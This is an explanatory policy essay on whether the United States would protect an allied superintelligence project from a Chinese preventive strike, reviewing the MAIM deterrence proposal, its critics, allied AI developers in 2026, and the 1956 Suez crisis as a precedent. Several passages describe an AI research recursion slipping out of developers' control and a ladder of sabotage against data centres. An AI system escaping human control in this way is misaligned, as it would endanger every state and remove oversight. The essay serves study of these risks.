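# Would the United States Protect an Ally's Superintelligence Project from a Chinese Strike?

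## The question and its terms

Treaties commit the United States to help defend more than thirty countries, including France, Britain and Japan. American companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and several of these allies want their own advanced AI to depend less on American suppliers. No government has had to say publicly what Washington would do if another great power, most likely China, threatened to wreck an ally's project because it was coming too close to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

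Suppose that, some years from now, a French-led consortium is a few months from matching the best American AI systems and expects to go well past them. Beijing tells Paris that it will disable the project if training continues. It does not say how, but it could use malware in a data centre's cooling system, a fire at a substation, or a missile. The French president then asks the White House to declare publicly that the United States will treat an attack on the project as an attack on itself.

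This scenario is invented, and no superpower has publicly threatened an ally's AI project. The idea behind the threat is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under that name, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening *preventive sabotage* (damaging a programme before it yields a dangerous capability).

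An American president could well agree to protect a French superintelligence project from a Chinese strike. If China wrecked a French data centre and the United States did nothing, Japan and South Korea would have to wonder whether the United States would honour its treaties with them, and China would have learned that such attacks work before trying one on a data centre in Texas. The United States might also want France to have a powerful system if China had one.

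A refusal is about as easy to imagine. The promise would commit the United States to risk war with a nuclear-armed state over a project it does not control and may not want, since French success would end the American lead. If American officials thought the French engineers were careless about safety, they might quietly agree with China that the project should be stopped. A promise to France would also make it hard to refuse one to Japan.

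### Patron, rival and the two fears

In the study of alliances, the *patron* is the stronger state, which promises to protect its ally, as the United States does for Japan. The *rival* is the state that threatens the ally or its programme, as the Soviet Union threatened West Germany in the Cold War and as China does in the French scenario.

*Extended deterrence* is a patron's threat to respond to an attack on its ally as it would to an attack on itself. Such a threat is hard to believe, because the patron would be accepting enormous losses on another country's behalf. American troops in West Berlin made the threat more believable. They could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but the Soviets would have had to kill Americans to take it, which made it much harder for Washington to stay out.

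Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, gave two fears inside such arrangements their usual names in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). *Entrapment* is the fear of being dragged into an ally's war over interests one does not share, or shares only in part. In the 1950s Eisenhower's government worried that Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, would pull it into a war with China over Quemoy and Matsu, two small island groups just off the Chinese coast. *Abandonment* is the fear of being left alone when the war comes. Richard Nixon assured South Vietnam in writing that he would respond with full force if the North broke the 1973 peace settlement, but South Vietnam fought its last campaign in 1975 without American forces. Either partner can feel either fear, but a patron usually worries more about entrapment and a weaker ally about abandonment.

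Snyder argued that easing one fear tends to worsen the other. A firm promise reassures the ally, but it frees the ally to take a harder line with the rival, which makes the war the patron dreads more likely. It also weakens the patron's bargaining power, since an ally that is sure of protection has less reason to listen. A vague promise preserves that power but leaves the ally looking for other ways to be safe. In the scenario, an unconditional American promise might lead Paris to reject a compromise with Beijing that it would otherwise have accepted, such as letting in foreign inspectors. This is a guess, and Snyder was writing about alliances among great powers, not AI.

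### Five responses

Washington has more choices than yes and no. The same five responses serve to classify the historical cases.

| Response | What Washington does in the French scenario | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to defend the programme | Declares that it will answer an attack on the project as an attack on the United States | Which acts of sabotage count |
| Warn the rival off | Tells Beijing that an attack would have serious consequences, and names none | Whether anything would follow |
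| Stand aside | Promises nothing and leaves the matter to Paris and Beijing | Whether France can protect the project alone |
| Stop the programme itself | Makes Paris halt, by pressure or by cutting off supplies | What France gets in return |
| Act jointly with the rival | Agrees limits with Beijing, and the two impose them on Paris | Whether American and Chinese projects accept the same limits |

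The line between a commitment and a warning is the hardest to draw in practice. A commitment names what the patron will protect and binds it to act, while a warning leaves it free to do little if the rival goes ahead. Diplomats often word their statements so that nobody can tell which they have given. Standing aside is not entirely neutral, because Beijing may well take American silence as permission.

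Stopping the programme usually means *alliance coercion*, in which the patron threatens to withdraw protection, money or technology unless the ally gives up. The United States has ways to do this to France. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, trains its models on processors from Nvidia, an American company, and Washington could try to block further sales. A government can also combine responses, for example by warning Beijing in public while pressing Paris in private to stop. If the French project ended this way, it would look from outside as if the United States had protected it.

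### Defending France and defending a French project

American officials could sincerely promise to defend France without promising anything about the consortium. A promise to defend territory depends on the kind of attack and where it lands. If Chinese missiles hit a data centre outside Paris, France has been attacked on its soil, whether or not the building held an AI project. A promise to defend a programme depends instead on the target, so it would have to cover acts that look little like an invasion, such as corrupting training data, bribing an engineer or stopping a shipment of processors.

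After an attack, Washington might also keep its promise to defend French territory by retaliating for the missiles, yet advise Paris not to rebuild the ruined project. Or it might offer to guarantee France's safety in exchange for closing the project. When Paris asks for a public commitment in the scenario, it is asking for a promise to protect the project, because it has had the territorial promise since 1949.

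### Allied developers at the end of 2026

No ally is close to the position the scenario gives France. The French company Mistral comes nearest. In October 2026 it released a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests and is run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The firm rated it the best model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. That rating also places Mistral ahead of every British and Japanese developer, if the London-based Google DeepMind counts as American, like its owner.

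OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52.7 on the same version of the index, according to Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*. Mistral's model was about level with GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI sells at a hundredth of Astra's price.

The gap is larger on the newer version of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, led with 58, and Astra had 57. Large 4 scores 26 in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, an undated list of Mistral's scores. The list does not name the version, but it gives 25 to the preview that scored 38 in October, so it almost certainly uses the new one. Mistral's scores fell because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, and 60% of the new index rests on private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily prepare for. The American lead has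 probably grown since, because PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 in November, though it does not say on which version.

Chinese companies are ahead of Mistral too. At least five Chinese models beat Mistral Large 4 in October, and the best of them on the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 46. So Beijing has no reason today to sabotage Mistral for fear of superintelligence.

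A single index hides differences between tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model works at a computer's command line, Journal du Net reports 22.7% for Large 4 and 59.6% for Astra. On a test of legal work, Large 4 scored 15.8% and Astra 5.4%. Tom's Hardware reports that Large 4 scored 81.7% on a cybersecurity test where Astra scored zero, but Astra declined some of the tasks, so its score is weak evidence of its ability. Strength in cyberattack might alarm a rival well before general intelligence did, so a threat could arrive earlier than the index totals suggest.

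Money and computing power explain much of the gap. Mistral trained Large 4 for two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, and in September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion, according to StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială*. Nvidia describes a 44-megawatt Mistral data centre under construction at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, and a target of 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027. Mistral wants up to a gigawatt by 2030. The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* reported in August that almost none of that capacity existed.

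The European Union has a second candidate. In June 2026 EUROPA, a consortium that the Italian company Domyn leads, won the European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The consortium is to build an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters, which the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) calls "a scale associated with the world's most advanced AI systems". Mistral has since built a model more than twice that size and still trails, so the parameter count is a poor guide to how competitive EUROPA will be. Domyn (2026) announced that the prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers. The grant lasts one year, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*. There was only one winner, so the EU has no substitute if EUROPA fails. The Canadian company Cohere bought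 Aleph Alpha, previously Germany's best-known independent developer, in April.

The newest projects date from 2 December 2026, when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a summit in Paris. Eight companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) agreed to work together. Mistral and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, are to develop European computing capacity for training advanced models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. The French presidency put the possible gain at up to €150 billion a year in extra European output by 2030–2035. Macron said the projects did not yet have fixed timetables or budgets, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*, which cited Bloomberg.

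At the same summit, seven EU states launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced more than €1 billion to start it, including €800 million over five years from private partners, and plans for 100 million hours a year on public graphics processors. That would keep about 11,400 processors running continuously, or be enough for some seventeen training runs the size of Mistral's if the machines are comparable, which nobody has said they are. The founders have not specified which sites will supply the hours, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. EFAI plans to work on models of the physical world and new learning methods more than on chatbots, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* expects it to open in the second quarter of 2027.

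EFAI complicates the question for Washington in a way that Mistral does not. Its computing would come from perhaps seven countries, so a promise to protect the programme would have to cover sites in all of them. The American chipmaker AMD is a founding partner, which gives the United States a stake in the laboratory and some leverage over it.

Some European specialists doubt that their governments should try to build a frontier system. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which a group of independent experts wrote between May and September 2026, covers both a European frontier project and guaranteed access to foreign systems. It concentrates on access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. If governments take that advice, the French scenario may never arise. It would require a very large increase in spending, or a discovery that made computing power matter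 less.

### Why nuclear programmes are the usual comparison

With no AI case to study, writers mostly turn to nuclear weapons, and the name MAIM echoes "mutual assured destruction". The main resemblance is timing. Building a bomb takes years and large, visible plants, so a state's rivals have time to notice and consider an attack before the first weapon exists. After that, attacking becomes far more dangerous. An AI project that needs enormous data centres might go through a similar period of vulnerability, with the same temptation for a rival to act early. The most relevant part of nuclear history is a series of cases in which an ally wanted the weapon, a hostile power objected, and the patron had to decide how to respond to both. Governments have since opened many of their files on those decisions, so historians can compare what officials said in public with what they told each other. The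 comparison with AI has limits, one of which is that a thief can copy a finished model but not a warhead.

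## Why China might threaten an ally's AI project

The French scenario assumes that Beijing would rather damage a foreign AI project than watch it succeed. The best-known argument for that view is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which introduced the idea of MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The three Americans base their forecast on what a state in China's position would want, and they cite no Chinese official who has threatened such sabotage.

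### From fear to deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the only state with superintelligence would speed up every kind of military research at once. It might build a cyberweapon able to wreck a rival's infrastructure, and so dominate other countries even while nuclear deterrence still held. At worst, it would overcome nuclear deterrence by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a defence that stopped any retaliatory strike. They call that position a *strategic monopoly*.

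They think the change could come fast because of an *intelligence recursion*, their term for AI systems carrying out AI research without human researchers. Suppose a developer has a system that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A lead of a few months might then grow too large for anyone to close.

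Developers could also lose control of a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this highly likely if anyone runs one at full speed with the safeguards of 2025. A Chinese government that accepted this reasoning would fear an American project either way, because the Americans could dictate terms to China if they kept control, and the system would endanger everyone, including China, if they lost it.

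On this account, a state has little reason to wait, because it may be unable to act once its rival has a strategic monopoly. Before then, the project is easy to attack. The largest data centres are above ground, where no current defence can protect them from the fastest missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

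An attacker could also start small. The paper describes a ladder that begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which the victim may mistake for ordinary technical trouble. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

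The threat is also meant to make an attack unnecessary. A government that expects its rivals to block any bid for dominance has little reason to make one, and some reason to admit inspectors who can confirm that a data centre only runs commercial services. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state in advance what they would do at each stage of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and leave them unfortified. They hope the standoff will last until the great powers can develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits. They deny recommending attacks, and compare themselves with the analysts who described mutual assured destruction (MAD) in the Cold War.

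### Doubts and replies

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a proposal. Only the forecast matters for the French scenario, and critics have disputed nearly every step of the reasoning behind it.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the fear is justified. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even very capable AI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its launch systems off any network. If so, China would remain very hard to invade or coerce after an American breakthrough, and would have less reason to take great risks to prevent one. Karl Mueller, who writes on preventive war for the research organisation RAND,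 adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. China's leaders could therefore still attack out of fear, even if Fearon is right.

Leaders who do accept the danger must still recognise it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (August 2025) raises this difficulty. Foreign governments can count processors and watch data centres go up, but they cannot easily see the new algorithms and training methods that progress also depends on. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government that watches the wrong signs might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It might also attack early, for fear that its rival was about to attack.

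Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered this and several other objections in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that the inspections they propose would help. They add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to notice and disrupt it. They also think a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

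The comparison with the power grid is generous because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas AI takes over AI research gradually, inside private companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this process. If so, the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter has no obvious starting point.

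Sabotage might also delay a project very little. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that a developer can rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites, though they don't estimate the delay. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, worry that a threatened state may as well carry on, because giving in would mean losing its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack.

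Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without being decisive, because it forces the target to spend money on protection and signals that worse will follow. They also say that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. This is a reasonable answer to the RAND researchers, because a penalty that grows with each refusal is worse than the loss of one programme. But such a penalty works only if the attacker is prepared to escalate, which carries a risk of war.

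Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined that risk in a 2025 RAND working paper. Rendall and colleagues cite it, along with Wildeford and Delaney, when they say it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

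Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for sole control of superintelligence is an act of aggression, and that people will come to see it that way, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd to many in 1930. Rendall and colleagues concede that a state might accept the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The objection is strong for missile strikes but much weaker for cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other without going to war.

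MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. Drawing partly on the RAND commentary, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear line that everyone can see crossed, warning of an attack, certainty about who carried it out, and a shared understanding of the rules. They call the other three doubtful: that the ability to retaliate survives a first strike, that retaliation succeeds, and that nobody loses control of the weapons.

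Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching device. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM means acting before a dangerous system exists, so the saboteur does not need to be identifiable. Their nearest parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The answer is fair, but it means the case for MAIM can no longer rest on MAD's record of several decades without nuclear war. Campaigns against unfinished weapons programmes have a much more mixed record, and outside powers often had to choose a side in them.

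### How likely a Chinese attack would be

Few people have put numbers on the forecast, but Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* does so for a Chinese attack on American AI. He thinks it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The first two estimates multiply to 42%, and all three to about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and he treats the three claims as largely independent, but they show where he thinks the argument could fail.

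China also has other ways to deal with an American lead. Mueller suggests that it might let the Americans go first, steal the results through espionage, and count on making better use of the technology. Sabotage would then destroy something China meant to copy. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more inclined than Americans to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race for it. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may keep them from seeing its dangers but makes a preventive war less likely.

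### When the target is an ally

None of this tells us directly what Beijing would do about a French, British or Japanese project. "Superintelligence Strategy" does not discuss an attack on an ally's project, or whether a patron should protect one. It mentions allies only in passing, as partners who pass on information about suspicious shipments. Its deterrence chapter is about superpowers and its non-proliferation chapter is mainly about terrorists and small pariah states, so neither covers a French consortium. The closest it comes is a general warning that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". That would cover France, though nothing suggests that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had France in mind.

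The critics, too, have mostly written about the United States and China, so any conclusion about allies must be inferred from arguments about American laboratories. Some of those arguments apply equally to allies. A French system that escaped human control would be as dangerous to China as an American one, and Beijing might worry more about it if it thought the French were neglecting safety to catch up.

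The fear of domination applies less clearly to an ally's project. France might want superintelligence so that it depends less on Washington, and a Chinese strategist could welcome that. But the American government's AI Action Plan, quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), calls it imperative that "the United States and its allies" win the race. A reader in Beijing could take the phrase literally and count a French success as an American one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think preventive war is more plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. Even if France promised not to use its system against China, it could not promise that the Americans would never obtain a copy.

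An ally might be a more tempting target than the United States because retaliation would probably be weaker. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but neither is likely to use them over a damaged data centre, and Japan has none. Any heavy non-nuclear response would depend on American help. Beijing might also hope that Washington had mixed feelings about an ally's project. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state's allies would be "gravely concerned" if it began an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too. China could threaten France to find out how concerned the Americans were.

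China might also threaten an ally's project to warn the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a ladder of escalation, in which a country uses early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. China could send the United States such a warning by damaging an allied project, at less risk than attacking an American laboratory. Its main aim in attacking the French data centre would then be to influence Washington. Nobody in this debate has proposed this, but it follows fairly easily from the idea of a ladder.

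Sabotage might also work better against an ally. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories at the frontier and mentions several more in Europe, including Mistral, that China would have to watch. An attack on one American company would leave the others running, but a European effort that depended on one or two large sites could lose most of its capacity in a single attack. The length of the delay would depend partly on Washington, because Mistral trains on American processors. The United States could shorten the delay by sending replacements quickly or lending space in American data centres, or lengthen it by doing nothing.

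The main reason to doubt that China would threaten an ally's project is that no ally is close to the frontier. Delaney stresses that the danger to China comes from the gap between its own AI and its rival's, and at the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were ahead of Mistral's. Even if a French project caught up with China, it would worry China less than the American projects still ahead of both. Attacking it would give up the advantage of surprise and invite retaliation without slowing the American projects. It might also push European governments closer to Washington. If a project publishes its models, as the EU's EUROPA consortium is meant to do, China can download them.

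Weaker retaliation would make an attack on an ally's project less risky for China, but it could not make up for a lack of motive. Delaney puts the chance that China would both fear disempowerment and act on it at 42% when the target is American. Suppose the chance that China would fear disempowerment by a French project were only 30%. Then even if China were certain to attack whenever it felt that fear, the combined chance would be 30%.

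A false alarm is easier to imagine than a justified one. Much of the computing capacity that Mistral plans would presumably serve customers, but from a distance it could look like preparation for an enormous training run. A real breakthrough is also possible, and might come from EFAI's research on learning methods. DeepSeek showed that a developer with modest resources can surprise governments that judge AI progress by counting processors. Beijing would have to guess whether its alarm was justified.

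China might also attack sites in allied countries for reasons that have little to do with the allies' own ambitions. Mueller lists spare capacity, including capacity in allied countries, among many measures that could make an attack less likely to succeed. If the United States spread its AI effort across allied countries, an American company's data centre in Japan or Britain would be part of the American programme, and China would have the same reasons to attack it as one in Texas. Mueller also notes that in a war over Taiwan, China and the United States might attack each other's AI industries simply to weaken or coerce each other. In that war, a data centre in Japan would be much closer to the fighting than one in the United States.

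An agreement between the superpowers may be the most plausible route to the French scenario. If threats of sabotage led China and the United States to slow down together, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope, an ally outside the agreement could catch up just by continuing. Delaney suggests that some country might attempt a secret breakout in that situation. Beijing would then have a much stronger motive to stop a French project than it has now, and it could say it was enforcing limits that Washington had accepted. American officials who had just made their own companies slow down would find it awkward to defend a French laboratory that had refused to.

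## Suez, 1956

In November 1956 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted Britain and France to leave Egypt. Moscow hinted at rocket attacks to force them out. President Dwight Eisenhower used money, oil and the United Nations to press them to leave, while preparing for war in case the Soviet Union attacked his allies.

The crisis began on 26 July, when Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, through which much of Western Europe's oil travelled. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would invade Egypt's Sinai peninsula and that Britain and France would then intervene, supposedly to separate the two armies. Israel attacked on 29 October. Britain and France began bombing Egypt two days later and landed troops on 5 November. The three countries had kept the plan from Washington. The French foreign minister, Christian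 Pineau, told the American ambassador about it only after the fighting had started, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*.

Some American officers sympathised with the aim. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, had told the National Security Council that summer that "Nasser must be broken" (Maloney 2026, *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*). Eisenhower disagreed. He feared that the Arab states would turn against the whole West, and the timing appalled his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, because Hungary was then in revolt against Soviet control. On 30 October Dulles lamented that the allies had acted "just when the whole Soviet fabric is collapsing" (State Department, *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30*). The administration "felt compelled to overturn" what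 its main European allies had done, according to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

### How Washington stopped its allies

Britain and France used their vetoes in the UN Security Council, so the matter went to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. On 2 November the Assembly voted 64 to 5 for an American resolution calling for a cease-fire and the withdrawal of foreign forces. The resolution could not force anyone to leave, but it gave American officials a condition to attach to their help. The day before the vote, Eisenhower had written in *Memorandum by the President* that the United States should suspend government shipments to countries in the battle area, avoid condemning any single nation, and be ready for further measures later.

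Britain's weak point was its currency. The government had fixed the pound at $2.80, and the Bank of England kept it there by spending dollars to buy pounds whenever others sold. The Bank tried to keep its reserves from falling below $2 billion, because it expected markets to take a lower figure as a sign that devaluation was coming. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, stresses that Britain earned more abroad than it spent there, even during the crisis. The danger came from speculators and from holders of pounds who feared a devaluation. Reserves fell slowly through October, and the attack on Egypt set off a run on the pound.

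The usual remedy for a run on the pound was to borrow dollars. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, had visited Washington in September and come home believing that the US Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, would help, though Humphrey had promised nothing. Macmillan also counted on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to member states in difficulty. Britain was its second-largest member and could normally expect a modest loan without much argument, but it needed American support to borrow enough to stop a run.

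The British cabinet accepted a cease-fire on 6 November, the day after the landings. By most accounts Macmillan told his colleagues that Britain had lost about £100 million of reserves in a week, when the true figure was nearer £30 million. If so, ministers gave way partly because Macmillan had overstated the losses.

The cease-fire did not bring the money Macmillan had expected, because Washington wanted Britain to comply with the whole resolution, which meant withdrawing its troops. Humphrey said he would support Britain once it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". He also warned that if Britain drew more than $561 million from the IMF, the most it could have without a special arrangement, it might start a run on the fund.

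Macmillan's deadline was 4 December, when he would have to announce that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. On 3 December the government said that its troops would leave, and set 22 December as the final date. Humphrey then dropped his objections so abruptly that he astonished the British officials in the room. He proposed that Britain draw the $561 million at once and arrange access to another $739 million, for a total of $1.3 billion. The IMF's board approved the package within days, with only Egypt abstaining.

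American officials refused to stop the run until Britain did what they wanted, though Boughton does not suggest that they started it. Diane Kunz's *The Economic Diplomacy of the Suez Crisis* (1991), the standard economic history, also treats American financial pressure as decisive and stresses how unequally it fell on the attackers. France had protected itself. Humphrey told the National Security Council on 8 November that the French had arranged about three weeks earlier to draw all they could from the IMF. But France was fighting under a joint command led by a British general and could hardly continue once Britain had stopped.

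Washington treated oil in much the same way. By 8 November eight or nine sunken ships blocked the canal, saboteurs had destroyed three pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq, and Saudi Arabia had banned shipments to Britain and France. Robert Anderson, a former deputy defense secretary working with the oil companies, expected Europe to be 10–15% short of oil even if every alternative route worked. Europe had about two weeks' supply of crude in stock. A committee of American oil companies had a plan to send more oil from the Gulf of Mexico.

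The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* records the argument over that plan. Herbert Hoover Jr., running the State Department while Dulles was in hospital, wanted to start quickly and warned that rationing would make Europeans bitterly anti-American. Humphrey wanted to wait until Britain and France complied with the UN. Eisenhower agreed to consider using the plan only when a cease-fire was in place and a UN force was working in Egypt. He wanted to avoid an Arab embargo as well as to punish Britain and France, since the plan relied on 800,000 barrels a day from the Middle East, which an embargo would have cut off. The companies did not get permission to start until the end of November.

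The United States declined to replace the oil its allies had lost through their own war, but it did not cut off the oil it normally sold them. Declining was cheaper for Washington than a cutoff would have been, and easier to defend in public.

### Bulganin's letters and the American reply

On the evening of 5 November Moscow radio broadcast letters from the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, to the British, French and Israeli leaders. Keesing's Record of World Events' *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (1956) prints the texts. Bulganin asked Prime Minister Anthony Eden how Britain would feel if a stronger state attacked it, and said that some countries could use "rocket techniques" instead of sending ships or aircraft. His letter to the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, referred more vaguely to "modern and terrible means of destruction". Bulganin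 told both men that the Soviet Union was determined to restore peace in the Middle East by force, but he never explicitly threatened to fire a rocket at London or Paris.

In a fourth letter, Bulganin proposed to Eisenhower that the Soviet and American navies and air forces act together, with UN backing, to end the attack on Egypt. This would have meant the United States acting against its own allies. Both governments wanted the attack to end, but the White House called the idea "unthinkable" and accused Bulganin of trying to distract the world from Hungary, where Soviet troops were crushing the revolt. It also warned that if any new forces entered the Middle East without a UN mandate, every UN member, including the United States, would have a duty to oppose them.

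That statement did not mention the threat to Britain and France. Neither did Eisenhower's formal reply of 11 November, *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Bulganin*. He was much clearer in private. At a small meeting on 5 November, he described the Soviet leaders as "scared and furious", compared their mood to Hitler's last days, and said that nothing was more dangerous than a dictatorship in that state. His speechwriter, Emmet Hughes, remembered him saying that the United States might have to hit the Soviets "with everything in the bucket". The next morning, according to the official note, he told advisers that a direct Soviet attack on Britain and France would put the United States at war, and that he could act even if Congress was not in session.

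Neither he nor most of his advisers expected it to happen. The American ambassador in Moscow thought that Bulganin had mentioned nuclear weapons for dramatic effect. The CIA judged that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a general war, and that its new missile could reach Britain and France only from bases in the satellite states. The military's intelligence committee objected that this assessment ignored aircraft. The objection was sound, because according to Maloney a Soviet bomber division in Ukraine was already standing by with nuclear weapons, which American intelligence did not know.

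On 6 November the Joint Chiefs proposed measures to make American forces readier for war. Eisenhower approved most of them, including a higher alert for North American air defence and the dispatch of two aircraft carriers with nuclear weapons to the mid-Atlantic. He refused to raise the readiness of Strategic Air Command, the nuclear bomber force, according to the State Department's *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone; the Threat of Soviet Intervention*. Raising it would have been the step most likely to alarm Moscow.

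The French wanted something firmer. Their ambassador in Washington, Hervé Alphand, went to the State Department on the evening of 5 November and said that if Soviet forces attacked British and French troops directly, NATO obligations would apply. According to the *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, November 5, 1956*, the American official Robert Murphy neither accepted nor rejected this, but suggested that the Soviets might act indirectly, through Syria or by sending Muslim volunteers to fight for Egypt. In Paris, Mollet and Pineau were waiting for the American answer to Bulganin. According to a cable in the State Department records, they would discuss a cease-fire but would not accept one that seemed to result from Soviet pressure.

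The public promise came on 13 November, a week after the fighting had stopped. General Alfred Gruenther, the American commander of NATO's forces in Europe, told reporters that Soviet rockets could not destroy the West's capacity to retaliate. If the Soviet Union fired them, he said, retaliation would follow "just as sure as day follows night", and the Soviet Union would be destroyed. TIME's *As Day Follows Night* (1956) reported that he spoke "with specific White House authority". This was an explicit commitment to answer an attack on the allies' home territory. But by then a rocket attack had become much less likely, and the promise could no longer encourage Britain and France to keep fighting.

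Some allies still had doubts about deterrence. In a NATO Council discussion released by NATO (2013), the Portuguese representative worried that Moscow might believe it could cripple the West before any effective retaliation. Another representative replied by pointing to Gruenther's statement.

On 14 November the Joint Chiefs raised Strategic Air Command's readiness after all, and sent tanker aircraft to Canada and Greenland. On 19 and 20 November more than twenty Soviet aircraft, probably bombers, flew towards the North Pole. Ten days later 72 American B-47 bombers flew into the Arctic and back over Canada, about half of them carrying nuclear weapons or weapon parts. Most of the bombs lacked the cores needed for a nuclear explosion. Maloney reads the flight as Eisenhower's answer to the Soviet one, but he found no document in which Eisenhower ordered it, and the Air Force had begun arranging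 it on 8 November, before the Soviet flight. Crews also rarely got to train with real weapons on board, so the flight was probably meant partly as training rather than as a message.

### Whether the rockets or the dollars worked

Maloney thinks that the allies gave way to Washington rather than to Bulganin, and the financial record supports him, at least for Britain. Troops stayed in Egypt for weeks after Bulganin's letters, and the British government announced their withdrawal on the day it secured the dollars. The Soviet threat may have added to the pressure for a cease-fire on 6 November, but it cannot explain the timing of the withdrawal. Still, because the letters arrived the day before the cease-fire, an observer in Cairo or Moscow could easily conclude that Bulganin had frightened the allies out of Egypt.

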